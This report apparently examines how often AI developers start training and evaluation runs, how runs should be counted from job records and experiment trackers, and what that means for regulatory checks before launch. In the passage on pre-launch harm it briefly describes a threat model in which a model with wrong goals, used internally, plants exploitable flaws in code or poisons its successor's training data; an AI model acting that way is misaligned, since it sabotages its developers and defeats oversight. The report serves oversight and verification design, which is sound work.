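# How Often AI Developers Train and Test Their Systems, and What That Means for Verification

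## What AI developers run before a model is released

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set these numbers through training, in which chips process large amounts of text or other data and a program adjusts the parameters slightly at each step. Before releasing a model, a developer runs many separate computing jobs. Some train a small trial model for a few hours, some use hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks, and some only test what the model can do, without changing it.

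Rules that the European Union and the United States enacted or proposed in 2025 focus mainly on systems that outside users can reach, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). Release is a convenient time for a check because it has a date and is publicly visible. Whether a check at release is enough depends on how many runs a developer starts in a year, how many of them could matter for safety, and whether someone outside the company could identify those in time to check them. A run here means one purposeful execution of a training or test program on a model, from its start to its planned end, including restarts after failures.

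### The making of one model

Most training runs happen early in development and are small. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), one of the fullest public accounts of this stage, describes how the company, which hosts and develops open models, made SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The team began with experiments called ablations, in which they changed one part of a working setup, such as the mix of data, trained the model briefly and checked whether its scores improved. In these runs, they trained the full-size model on 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, instead of the final 11 trillion. A lighter ablation, with a 1-billion-parameter model, takes about a day and a half on eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The team ran more than 100 ablations. Each one produces scores and a small model that nobody will use, and only the team sees these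 results unless it publishes them, as Hugging Face did.

Then comes pretraining, the long run in which the model learns to predict text. SmolLM3's occupied 384 chips for 30 days, or 384 × 30 × 24 = 276,480 chip-hours (engineers often write GPU-hours, after the type of chip). Chip-hours measure how long the hardware was busy. The other common unit, FLOP, counts the arithmetic itself, in floating-point operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, convert between the two with a formula that comes down to this:

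FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak rate that the run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% for pretraining, and a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is the H100's peak at a common level of numerical precision. Under these assumptions, SmolLM3's main run used between 1.5 × 10²³ and 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP. An inspector who knows a developer's chip-hours but not the utilisation can therefore estimate the amount of arithmetic only to within a factor of about two.

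During training, the program regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's parameters. Engineers need checkpoints to resume a run after hardware fails. They can also branch from one, training the same half-finished model in two directions. Hugging Face had to restart its main run after 1 trillion tokens because of an unexpected scaling problem. Checkpoints also matter for oversight because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run one as a working model, weeks or months before release. At this stage, the training team and the cluster's managers can see what is going on. If the developer rents its chips, their owner can probably tell that a large block is busy, but not necessarily what it is computing.

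Olmo 3 is a better guide to the later stages, because its developer, the nonprofit research institute Ai2, publishes nearly everything about its models. The announcement, Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), describes two further rounds of pretraining, first on harder material such as mathematics and code and then on very long documents. The model then learns to imitate worked examples, and after that to prefer better answers over worse ones. The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it according to a score. Ai2 released a checkpoint from each major milestone. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), says that it took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s to get from the start of training to the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter "Think" model. The stages after pretraining took only about nine of those days, but the team ran each stage several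 times with different settings. An outsider who sees one RL stage in a diagram should therefore expect several runs behind it.

Developers run evaluations throughout this work. An evaluation run loads a checkpoint, sets it questions or tasks and records the results, without changing the parameters. Evaluation took a larger share of the computing work in Olmo 3's later stages, partly because reasoning models write long answers. The largest developers also test for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on severe risks, provides for such tests during development as well as before deployment. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that connects every research workload in which a model produces output, including those for training and evaluation, so the company now has a central view of much of this work. Outsiders have mostly had to wait for the published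 results, but in November 2026 OpenAI gave four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) a secure place to work on site, under the arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Before a model is released to the public, the developer's own staff may already be using it. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that develops it, where it does real work such as writing code or helping to build the next model. Internal deployment is a service with no planned end. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This stage can also overlap with training. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, quote Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during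 the later stages of its development". The public knows this because Anthropic disclosed it, and Charnock and colleagues point out that no standard procedure exists for reporting such use.

Once a model is released, the public account of its history usually covers only the runs that led to it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a technical report, includes a table of GPU-hours that covers the "released lineage" and explicitly excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations. Training can also continue after release. Ai2 resumed its RL run after Olmo 3 came out, trained for another 21 days on 224 chips, and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

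### Two meanings of "launch"

Engineers use "launch" to mean either starting a job on a cluster, as when Hugging Face writes of launching ablations, or releasing a model to the public, as when Ai2 writes of the Olmo 3 launch. A legal duty that applied to "each launch" would arise once for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 if the word meant public release, and more than a hundred times if it meant starting a job.

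From here on, this report uses "launch" only for the release of a model to users outside the developer, and "start" for runs and jobs. A job is one entry in the cluster's scheduler, the software that allots chips. One run may take many jobs because engineers resubmit the work after a crash. The final training run produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs account for less than half of what developers spend on computing for research and development.

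*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, found that in most of the cases it reviewed, a reader could take "deploy" to cover more than public or commercial release. In this report, "internal deployment" means use by the developer's own staff or systems for real work, whether or not the model is ever released.

### What scrutiny at launch takes for granted

A rule that requires scrutiny at launch depends on three assumptions: that launches are few, that an inspector can identify them, and that serious risk begins there. Kwon and Casper trace a similar set to product regulation, in which development and deployment happen at separate times, risk comes from use outside the company, and duties begin when the product enters the market. These assumptions fit a language model less well than they fit a toaster, though some are weaker than others.

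The safest of these assumptions is probably that developers launch few models, although the count depends on what the drafter defines as one model. Ai2's announcement in November 2025 covered two base models, two Think models, an Instruct model and a set of RL experiments with four series of checkpoints. Ai2 added more three weeks later. Together, these could count as two launches or ten. Hugging Face advises teams to build a new model every two or three months. Even on a generous count, a developer would probably launch tens of models a year, and a competent inspectorate could keep up with that.

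A product launch is easier to identify than a new model, because a product on the market leaves traces in user reports, press coverage and researchers' tests, while it is harder to say which changes produce a new model. Olmo 3.1 Think came from extending its predecessor's RL run, and Ai2 reports gains of more than 20 points on one test of instruction-following. Whoever drafts the rules has to decide whether a change like that calls for a fresh check. A model used inside the company may have no launch date, since it can move gradually from experiment to daily tool without entering the market. Kwon and Casper argue that internal systems can change continuously, through further training and new connections to other software, because no customer is waiting for a stable version.

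Serious risk seems to begin before launch, and some of the best evidence for this comes from a developer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI had just delayed some of its own training, and it had preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. These admissions are worth taking seriously because a company has little to gain from making them.

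Harm can occur before launch in at least two ways, both of which Charnock and colleagues list. A thief could copy a checkpoint, or a model that pursues the wrong goals, and that staff already use for research, could put exploitable flaws into code or poison its successor's training data.

Launch still matters because it opens the model to a large number of strangers, which sharply increases exposure to public misuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and places protection against misuse under external deployment. A check at launch is well timed for misuse but late for theft or sabotage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, covers externally deployed models, and internal ones only in some cases. But OpenAI's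 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier RL run, which would tie the check to the run rather than to the launch date.

### Number, compute and risk

Even if danger can arise before launch, it doesn't follow that someone must inspect every run, because most runs are tiny. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025), a study of how well further training works on heavily trained models, involved more than 450 training runs on models of up to 1 billion parameters. The whole project took an estimated 3,000 GPU-hours, an average of fewer than seven per run. SmolLM3's main run used about 90 times as much as all of those runs combined. An inspector who ranked the two developers by their number of runs would start with the one that used far less compute.

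| Work | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* | over 450 | about 3,000 |
| SmolLM3 ablations | over 100 | 115,200 |
| SmolLM3 main pretraining run | 1 | 276,480 |
| Extra RL training for Olmo 3.1 Think | 1, resumed | about 113,000 |
| Released RL run in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | 1 | 763 |

A large number of runs is not a problem if nearly all of them are trivial and someone can tell which ones are. Suppose a developer starts N runs a year and a fraction p of them deserve a real check. If sorting one run takes time s and checking one takes time c, the total time is N × s + N × p × c. With invented figures of 10,000 runs, of which one in a thousand matters, there are ten checks a year, which is manageable even if each takes weeks. The other 9,990 runs only need sorting, and s is close to zero if the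 developer's records allow a computer to do it. Problems arise when the records are missing or false, or when the inspector sorts by the wrong feature.

The amount of computing work, or compute, that a run uses is a better guide to its risk than the number of runs, but a run that uses a lot of compute is not necessarily risky. A failed run can use thousands of chip-hours and produce nothing that anyone would want to steal or misuse. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the compute behind the Moshi model, found that debugging and failed runs took almost 14% of the total.

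The opposite case is more worrying. An evaluation may last only an afternoon and change no parameters, but that may be long enough to cause harm if the model is good at hacking and has tools and a route to the internet. OpenAI's August 2026 rules seem to reflect this. The company requires its new monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one it calls Sol. It extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools once it judged that Astra's cyber capabilities might be critical. These criteria depend on what the model can do and what it can reach, and they set no minimum number of chip-hours. An inspector who selected runs by chip-hours alone would exclude a short test of Astra along with the ablations.

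## Deciding what counts as one run

Before an inspector can sort a developer's runs by chip-hours or any other measure, someone has to decide where one run stops and the next begins. Engineers use the word "run" loosely. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ten days of training one model on 1,000 GPUs as 28 runs, because it counts a new run at every restart. If a restart continues the same run instead, those ten days are only part of one run.

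A rule could count scheduler jobs, runs including their restarts, experiments made up of many runs, models together with everything derived from them, or amounts of compute. Different people hold the records for different units. Some of the counts can also change greatly when nothing relevant to safety has changed, which a developer can exploit or cause by accident.

### Jobs and restarts

The scheduler job is the easiest unit to count because software on the cluster records each one. The cluster's operator, which may be the developer or a company that rents it chips, holds these records. Each record describes a request for hardware, including who made it, how many chips they got and for how long, but it need not include the program's purpose.

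Hardware failures inflate the count of runs. In large training runs the chips have to finish each step together, so one broken chip can stop all the others. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of pretraining Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 chips. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or because operators changed the configuration or the data. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled almost all of the recoveries, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time.

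Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of one run, or one every 2.8 hours on average. If each interruption led to a new job, those 54 days would appear as 467 jobs. The number of job records may be lower, since some systems can recover from an interruption within an existing job.

Even this log needs careful reading. Meta attributes 58.7% of unexpected interruptions to GPUs, but its own counts give 268 out of 419, or 64%. Wan and colleagues cite the log as evidence of a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that interval comes from dividing the 54 days by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones. Counting only hardware problems gives an interval of about four hours.

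Recovery software also changes the number of jobs. *PHOENIX* (2026) presents a system that replaces failed machines without restarting the whole job. In a test with a small model on 64 machines, with two failures timed at random from Meta's failure rate, training recovered to the point it had reached in about 30 seconds each time. The usual method took 150 seconds per restart and then had to repeat the lost work. If developers had to report every job start, one that installed such a system would report fewer starts for the same training.

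It isn't quite safe for an inspector to ignore every restart that follows a hardware fault. ByteDance's engineers restarted jobs by hand 9,582 times in three months to change code or data. Their system also holds some code changes back until a failure forces a restart, so a restart logged as a chip failure can also introduce new code. The inspector needs to know whether the code, data or settings changed, and the job record alone may not show that.

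The count also depends on how someone queries the records. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the Slurm scheduler's accounting command, explains that when several records match one job number, the command displays only the latest unless the user asks for duplicates. In a support case, SchedMD's *Node used for job not reflected in sacct*, job 8573 appears once by default, as a completed job on node 11. The duplicates option shows a second record, because the job had first run on node 10 and gone back into the queue. An auditor who asks for "the job list" could therefore get a count that is too low, even if no one lied.

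Conversely, one submission can contain many jobs, because job arrays let a user submit similar jobs together. CIIRC's *Job Arrays*, a guide to a Czech research institute's cluster, gives a one-line command that creates 1,000 jobs. Some people would count these as one submission and others as 1,000.

### Rollbacks and branches

Counting a run together with its restarts removes most of this noise. The training team usually keeps the record in an experiment tracker, software that logs each run's settings and scores. But a tracker's definition of a run can differ from this one. The Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a Harvard guide to the Weights & Biases tracker, distinguishes three ways to continue an earlier run. A user can resume an interrupted run under the same identifier, rewind it to an earlier step and overwrite its history, or fork it, which creates a new run.

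According to Weights & Biases, a user setting determines whether a crashed run keeps its identifier. Rewinding a run leaves the count unchanged and forking adds one, but Weights & Biases' *Rewind a run* generally recommends forking because rewinding has performance problems. The same rollback can therefore add one run to the tracker or none, for reasons unrelated to the model. The number of tracker entries can also depend on how often training crashes, as the number of job records does. For example, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of pretraining on 504 GPUs, calculates lost time from 23 "runs" that ended abnormally.

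*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes rollbacks in unusual detail. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. It calls resuming from the latest checkpoint a restart, and resuming from an earlier one a rollback. Engineers and monitoring software made 40 rollbacks while pretraining the largest model, mostly after a sudden jump in the loss, which measures the model's prediction error. At one point the training program resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times, and got past the problem only after a rollback of another 500 steps. A later stage of training added 30 restarts and three more rollbacks. In total, training resumed over a hundred times, but the public training logs for this model list eight runs.

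A rollback belongs to the original run as long as the developer really abandons the work it undoes. The K2-Horizon team separates the "accepted trajectory", the chain of segments that led to the final model, from the branches it discarded. Those branches still used chips, and any surviving checkpoints from them are usable models. The deepest rollback undid 4,217 steps of about 33.6 million tokens each, or roughly 140 billion tokens. That is more text than Hugging Face used for one of its full-size ablations, and an outsider who estimated compute from the final model's official token count would miss it.

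It makes sense to count a new run when the developer keeps training on both sides of a branch or starts a branch for a different purpose. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how long large training jobs take to start up, describes engineers returning to a checkpoint and restarting several times to find out why the loss rose, which is part of the original run. It also describes several teams applying different strategies to one base model, and each of those is a separate run. For K2-Horizon's largest model, the developers trained five RL specialists from one checkpoint, in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, and then merged their parameters, which took a few minutes. I would count that as five RL runs and one resulting model.

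Some boundaries between runs stay arbitrary. The same model's pretraining had two phases. The second started from the first phase's parameters, but with a new data mix, the step counter reset to one, and none of the training program's accumulated running statistics. The phases could count as two runs because the data changed, or as one because they were part of a single plan. Either count works if the record of the second phase names the checkpoint it started from, so that nobody can make a long run look short by splitting it.

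The hardware doesn't determine what counts as one run either, since Epoch AI considers it possible to add newly bought chips partway through a run. Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Long runs can span two reporting years, so an annual count needs a rule, such as assigning each run to the year it started.

### Sweeps and experiments

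In a sweep, a team trains similar models many times with different settings to find which settings work best. The K2-Horizon team ran a sweep to choose a batch size, the amount of text per training step. It tried three model widths, two batch sizes and nine learning rates, which control how far each step adjusts the parameters. If the team ran each combination once, it used 3 × 2 × 9 = 54 runs to answer one question.

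Counting experiments means counting the questions a team asked. Of the five units, this is probably the closest to how researchers think about their work, and it is the hardest to check. A team may record its experiments in a planning document, in a chat thread or not at all, and it can describe the same 54 runs as one experiment on batch size or as three, one for each width.

Grouping runs can also hide large differences in size. To plan Llama 3, Meta trained models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each. The largest of these runs used about 1,700 times as much compute as the smallest. An inspector would therefore learn little from an entry for "one scaling experiment" unless it also gave the size of the largest run.

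### Models that come from other models

Someone who worries about theft or misuse may care less about runs than about the models they produce, so the natural unit is a model with all its descendants. The developer's checkpoint store and release notes record these models, but outsiders can see only the records of launched ones. In a discussion under backslashN's 2026 LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is a further-trained Fable 5.0 and not a newly pretrained model. Even well-informed outsiders have to guess because the public record doesn't settle the question.

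Continued pretraining trains a finished model on more text. It counts as a new run because the earlier one had reached its planned end, but it stays in the same family. Repeated RL on one base model is counted the same way, so ten RL runs from one checkpoint are ten runs in one family. Ai2's extra training for Olmo 3.1 Think is also a new run in the same family, even though engineers would say that they had resumed the old run.

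A released model can have many parents, so a diagram that gives each model only one can leave some out. Meta, for example, took Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training and, at each stage, averaged models from experiments with different data or settings.

Distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), is harder to classify. The K2-Horizon team used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to write solutions to mathematics problems, which produced about 800 billion and 424 billion tokens of training text, respectively. Counting distillation as descent would place K2-Horizon partly in two other developers' model families, but not counting it would let a developer transfer much of a restricted model's ability to a "new" model with no recorded history. A sensible compromise is to count the student's training as a separate run and record the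 teacher alongside the starting checkpoint.

Continuous training doesn't fit the definition of a run, because it has no planned end. Suppose a developer adjusts a deployed assistant every night, using that day's feedback. A year of this could count as one run, as 365, or as none if the rule counts only completed runs. The drafter has to decide when one run ends and the next begins. Starting a new run each month would be easy to administer and give twelve runs a year, though a month is a long time if the model changes quickly. The rule could also end a run early when training passes a set amount of compute, or when the developer gives the model new tools.

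### Tests and trials

Evaluations need their own count because one evaluation can contain thousands of trials. The K2-Horizon team averaged its scores over 32 tries per question on a mathematics contest and 16 on a set of science questions. On a 30-question test, 32 tries per question produce 960 answers. These answers belong to one evaluation run because they are repeated measurements of one model under the same conditions, made to reduce the effect of chance.

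A separate attempt begins when the tester changes the checkpoint, instructions, tools or safeguards, or when someone sees the result and decides to test again. A developer that repeats a dangerous-capability test until the score falls below a limit has made several attempts, even if the settings never changed, and an inspector needs to see all of them.

Replacing a trial lost to a technical fault doesn't make a new evaluation, provided that the retry starts from the original prompt and the loss had nothing to do with the model's answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL system that retries this way, where a hardware fault can destroy a model's attempts at its tasks. The lost trial should still stay in the log if the model had access to real systems, because a restart can't undo what the model did there.

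### Compute as the unit

Measuring compute instead of counting runs avoids most of these boundary problems, because splitting a run in two doesn't change the total. Cluster operators and cloud billing departments also have reason to record chip-hours. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer uses to make a model, because a narrow definition creates loopholes. How to add up compute towards a legal threshold is a separate problem.

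Chip-hours do change for irrelevant reasons. With faster chips or better software, the same training takes fewer chip-hours. During ByteDance's ten days, for example, utilisation rose as engineers tuned the code. FLOP is steadier, but it is usually an estimate. Neither figure alone shows whether a million chip-hours went to one model or to ten thousand small ones.

### One project in every unit

In a hypothetical project, a developer sweeps over 1,000 settings, pretrains a model on 4,000 chips for 50 days, and continues pretraining for five more days. It then trains five RL versions from one checkpoint, merges them, distils the merged model into a smaller one, and launches both. Along the way, it runs 50 tests on each of 40 checkpoints. Every restart creates a new job record.

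| Work | Runs | Job starts | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Pretraining | 1 | 241 | 4,800,000 |
| Continued pretraining | 1 | 20 | 480,000 |
| RL versions | 5 | 40 | 480,000 |
| Distillation | 1 | 10 | 240,000 |
| Evaluations | 2,000 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| **Total** | **3,008** | **3,311** | **6,056,000** |

The cluster's records contain 3,311 job starts. If the developer submitted the sweep as one array and the tests as one array per checkpoint, a summary that counted each array once and ignored restarts would show 49 entries for the same work. A research manager might describe six experiments, one for each row. The project has two launches, and one family if distillation counts as descent. Someone who counts only the main pretraining run would say the project had one run. Counting every attempt at a test question gives 3.2 million trials, if each test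 has 100 questions and the model tries each one 16 times.

The number of jobs and chip-hours can change without making the final model any more or less dangerous. If the chips had failed twice as often, the developer would have recorded 303 more job starts but the same number of runs. If an engineer had written one program to train all 1,000 sweep models in turn, the job count would have dropped by 999. If the chips had been twice as fast, the developer would have used half as many chip-hours.

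The run count is steadier, but most of the runs it includes are small. Eight of the 3,008 runs used 99% of the chip-hours, and two-thirds of all runs were evaluations.

### Which unit to use

A run together with its restarts is the best unit to count for a duty to notify someone or carry out a check before work begins. It has a start, a purpose and a person who decided on it, and hardware failures don't increase the count. The rule should specify whether evaluations count, since they make up most of the runs in the example.

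Job records are more useful as evidence than as a unit of regulation. An inspector can use them to check whether the developer's list of runs is complete, because every run must be allocated chips. On a larger scale, total compute can show that the list leaves some compute unaccounted for, but not what that compute was used for.

A check before launch or an investigation after an incident should track the model and any models derived from it. If investigators find a flaw in one checkpoint, they need to know which later models inherited the flaw or were trained on the checkpoint's outputs. Grouping runs by experiment helps explain why a developer did the work, and a drafter could accept one entry for a whole sweep if it gives the number of runs and the size of the largest.

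These units are easier to combine if the developer keeps one record per run, listing its purpose, starting checkpoint, any teacher models, job numbers and chip-hours. The invented project would have 3,008 records, and software could generate nearly all of them when the jobs start. An inspector could sort the records by size and read the eight largest first, then look for evaluations that gave a capable model tools or internet access.

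## Counting runs from job records and engineering practice

No frontier developer publishes a full count of its runs, or even of its jobs. But a few organisations have released job records from their own clusters, and the way engineers work on training code helps explain why those records are so long.

### Why engineers start so many runs

The code that trains a model changes daily, and engineers manage those changes much as other programmers do. They use version control, which records each change with its author and date and lets the team compare versions or return to an earlier one. When an engineer proposes a change, a server typically builds the new version and runs automated tests before the change joins the shared code, a practice called continuous integration. Some tests take too long to run for every change, so teams often leave them for a nightly build, which covers everything merged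 that day.

Most of these tests need no model. One might check that a program splits a text file correctly, which takes an ordinary processor a fraction of a second. But some mistakes in training code can leave the program running normally while the model learns less than it should, and engineers find those only by training something. The server can train a tiny model for a few hundred steps and compare its loss with the loss from the previous version of the code. Before a large run, teams also tend to try the whole setup at small scale and then briefly on all the chips, because some memory and network faults appear only at full size. Unlike the file-splitting test, each of these trials is a run, because it executes a training program on a model.

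Frequent changes can therefore produce many runs with little compute. In an invented example, 500 engineers each merge four changes per working day, and every change triggers three five-minute tests, each on one GPU. Over 250 working days, that makes 1.5 million runs but only 125,000 GPU-hours, less than half of what SmolLM3's main run used.

How often developers test models is a better guide to the real number than an ordinary software firm's test count. Nearly all of the firm's tests would be of the file-splitting kind, and GPUs are expensive enough that a team has reason to ration the tests that need them. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) gives a measured rate from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which developed language models on a cluster of 2,416 GPUs called Kalos. Between March and August 2023, evaluations made up 92.9% of the cluster's roughly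 20,000 GPU jobs, or about 100 evaluation jobs a day and 29 for every pretraining job.

The amount of code to test has grown a lot since then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because the company's model Claude now writes most of it. If tests increase in proportion to changes, automatic runs have multiplied too, but perhaps not eightfold, since Anthropic counts lines of code and one change can contain any number of lines. A Claude model also reviews every proposed change before it is merged. These reviews are internal deployment, so they increase the company's internal use of models but not the number of runs.

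### What published job records contain

The largest of these public records comes from Meta. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) analysed 11 months of jobs on two clusters. RSC-1 has 16,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and serves machine learning in general, including some prominent language models. RSC-2 has 8,000 A100s and concentrates on computer vision. Users submitted about 7,200 jobs a day to RSC-1 and 4,400 to RSC-2. Over the 11 months, that came to four million jobs, which used more than 150 million GPU-hours.

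On RSC-1, 60% of jobs completed. Another 24% failed because the program returned an error, and 10% lost their chips to a job with higher priority. Hardware problems affected only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for almost 19% of GPU time, because a job on thousands of chips is much more likely to include a faulty one.

The clusters' rules also affect the count. No job may last longer than seven days, so a 50-day run needs at least eight jobs even if nothing breaks. When a health check stops a job, the system puts it back in the queue under the same job number. In one case, a job on 1,024 GPUs crashed and went back into the queue 35 times, causing 548 interruptions to other jobs, which appear in the records of people who had nothing to do with the fault. Kokolis and colleagues group the jobs that belong to one training task into a "job run", which is close to what "run" means here,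 but their total of four million is a count of jobs.

The Shanghai record is smaller and more specialised. It covers Kalos and a second cluster, Seren, which the lab devoted to language models with 7 billion to more than 123 billion parameters. The two clusters ran 1.09 million jobs in six months, about 410,000 of them without a GPU. The median GPU job lasted two minutes. About 40% of jobs failed, and most errors occurred near the start of a job.

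| Cluster | GPUs | Jobs per day | Jobs per day per 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta RSC-1 | 16,000 | 7,200 | 450 |
| Meta RSC-2 | 8,000 | 4,400 | 550 |
| Seren (GPU jobs only) | 2,288 | about 3,600 | about 1,580 |
| Kalos (GPU jobs only) | 2,416 | about 110 | about 45 |

The Seren and Kalos clusters belonged to the same lab, had nearly the same number of chips, and have records covering the same months, yet Seren received about 35 times as many GPU jobs per chip. Kalos's jobs were larger, averaging 26.8 GPUs against 5.7 on Seren. The number of chips therefore predicts the number of jobs poorly, and an estimate made by multiplying a developer's chips by one of these rates depends largely on which cluster the rate came from.

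Newer records are thinner, but they don't suggest that jobs have become rare. In the one week that *BootSeer* covers, users submitted more than 28,000 jobs to a single cluster, which was one of many in a large organisation's datacentre. The jobs requested over 700,000 GPUs in total, or about 25 each. (Most of those requests were for the same chips at different times.)

Restarts still inflate the totals. The 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* ran 224 multi-machine training sessions in 73 days, about three a day. Its software retried failed sessions automatically, typically 11 minutes after the previous attempt. Twelve chains of retries produced 73 attempts, and training resumed in only four of them. Counting each attempt as a run would give 73 runs when there were at most 12.

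### Which jobs use the chip-hours

On Meta's RSC-1 and RSC-2 clusters, over 90% of jobs used less than one eight-GPU server, and these jobs took less than 10% of GPU time. Jobs on 256 or more GPUs took about 66% of the time on RSC-1 and 52% on RSC-2. The pattern was even more extreme on the Kalos cluster, where pretraining made up 3.2% of jobs and 94% of GPU time. Evaluations were more numerous but used only 0.8% of GPU time. The average pretraining job on Kalos used about 3,400 times as much GPU time as the average evaluation.

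Meta's figures also give a rough upper limit on the number of large jobs that lasted a day or longer. A job that holds 256 GPUs for a full day uses 256 × 24 = 6,144 GPU-hours. If jobs using at least 256 GPUs took two-thirds of the 150 million GPU-hours, then at most about 16,000 of them, or 0.4% of the four million jobs, lasted that long. The true number must be well below this because many of these jobs used far more than 256 GPUs, and it would be lower still if restarted jobs were counted as part of the same run.

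However, an inspector who looked only at the very largest jobs would miss most of Meta's compute, which went to mid-sized jobs. Jobs on around 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of the company's jobs and used 12% of its GPU resources.

Keeping only the completed jobs in a job list removes some of the most important work. It does remove a good deal of clutter, since an engineer who mistypes a setting five times leaves five failed jobs for a single run. But on the Shanghai clusters, completed jobs used only 20 to 30% of GPU resources. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a report on a cluster where a single tenant developed language models, found that jobs cancelled by their users dominated GPU time, while failed jobs took 0.3%. The report notes that people often can't tell in advance how many steps a large training job will need. Presumably they set a generous limit and stop the job when the model is good enough,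 which leaves a successful run with the status "cancelled". An inspector can avoid discarding such runs by sorting jobs by GPU-hours, and can then join the jobs that continue from one another's checkpoints.

Job records are much less useful for finding out what a job did. *OmniPilot* (2026), which describes a tool that advises users on running language models, collected 500,000 job records from a shared cluster's scheduler but could identify only 903 jobs that seemed to use vLLM, a common program for running such models. It concluded that the scheduler's data couldn't support the planned cluster-wide tool. The scheduler records how busy the hardware was and how the job ended, but not which model it ran. To protect users' privacy, the researchers chose not to read their job scripts. An inspector with legal powers might read them, but would then depend on how clearly the engineers had named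 their files.

### When AI agents start the experiments

The Meta and Shanghai records date from 2023 and 2024, when people decided on most experiments. AI agents, models that use tools and work through long tasks with little supervision, now make some of those decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents built on Claude worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings and tried again. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked in parallel.

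Anthropic scored the work by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but Anthropic states that the agents designed every experiment themselves.

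Anthropic reports the project's hours and cost, but not how many experiments it ran. Nine agents would each need about 89 hours, or less than four days, to reach 800 hours in total. The project would have produced 800 runs if each agent started one experiment an hour, or 4,800 if each started one every ten minutes. Either way, it used little compute, since $18,000 buys 6,000 GPU-hours at an assumed $3 each, about 2% of SmolLM3's main run.

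Agents also start training runs during evaluations. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, so one evaluation contains a series of tiny training runs. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A drafter could reasonably let the entry for the evaluation cover these runs, as long as the developer discards the small models afterwards. If an agent trained a large model during a test, that run would need its own entry.

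#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up a frontier developer comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with roughly 2.5 full-time-equivalent staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

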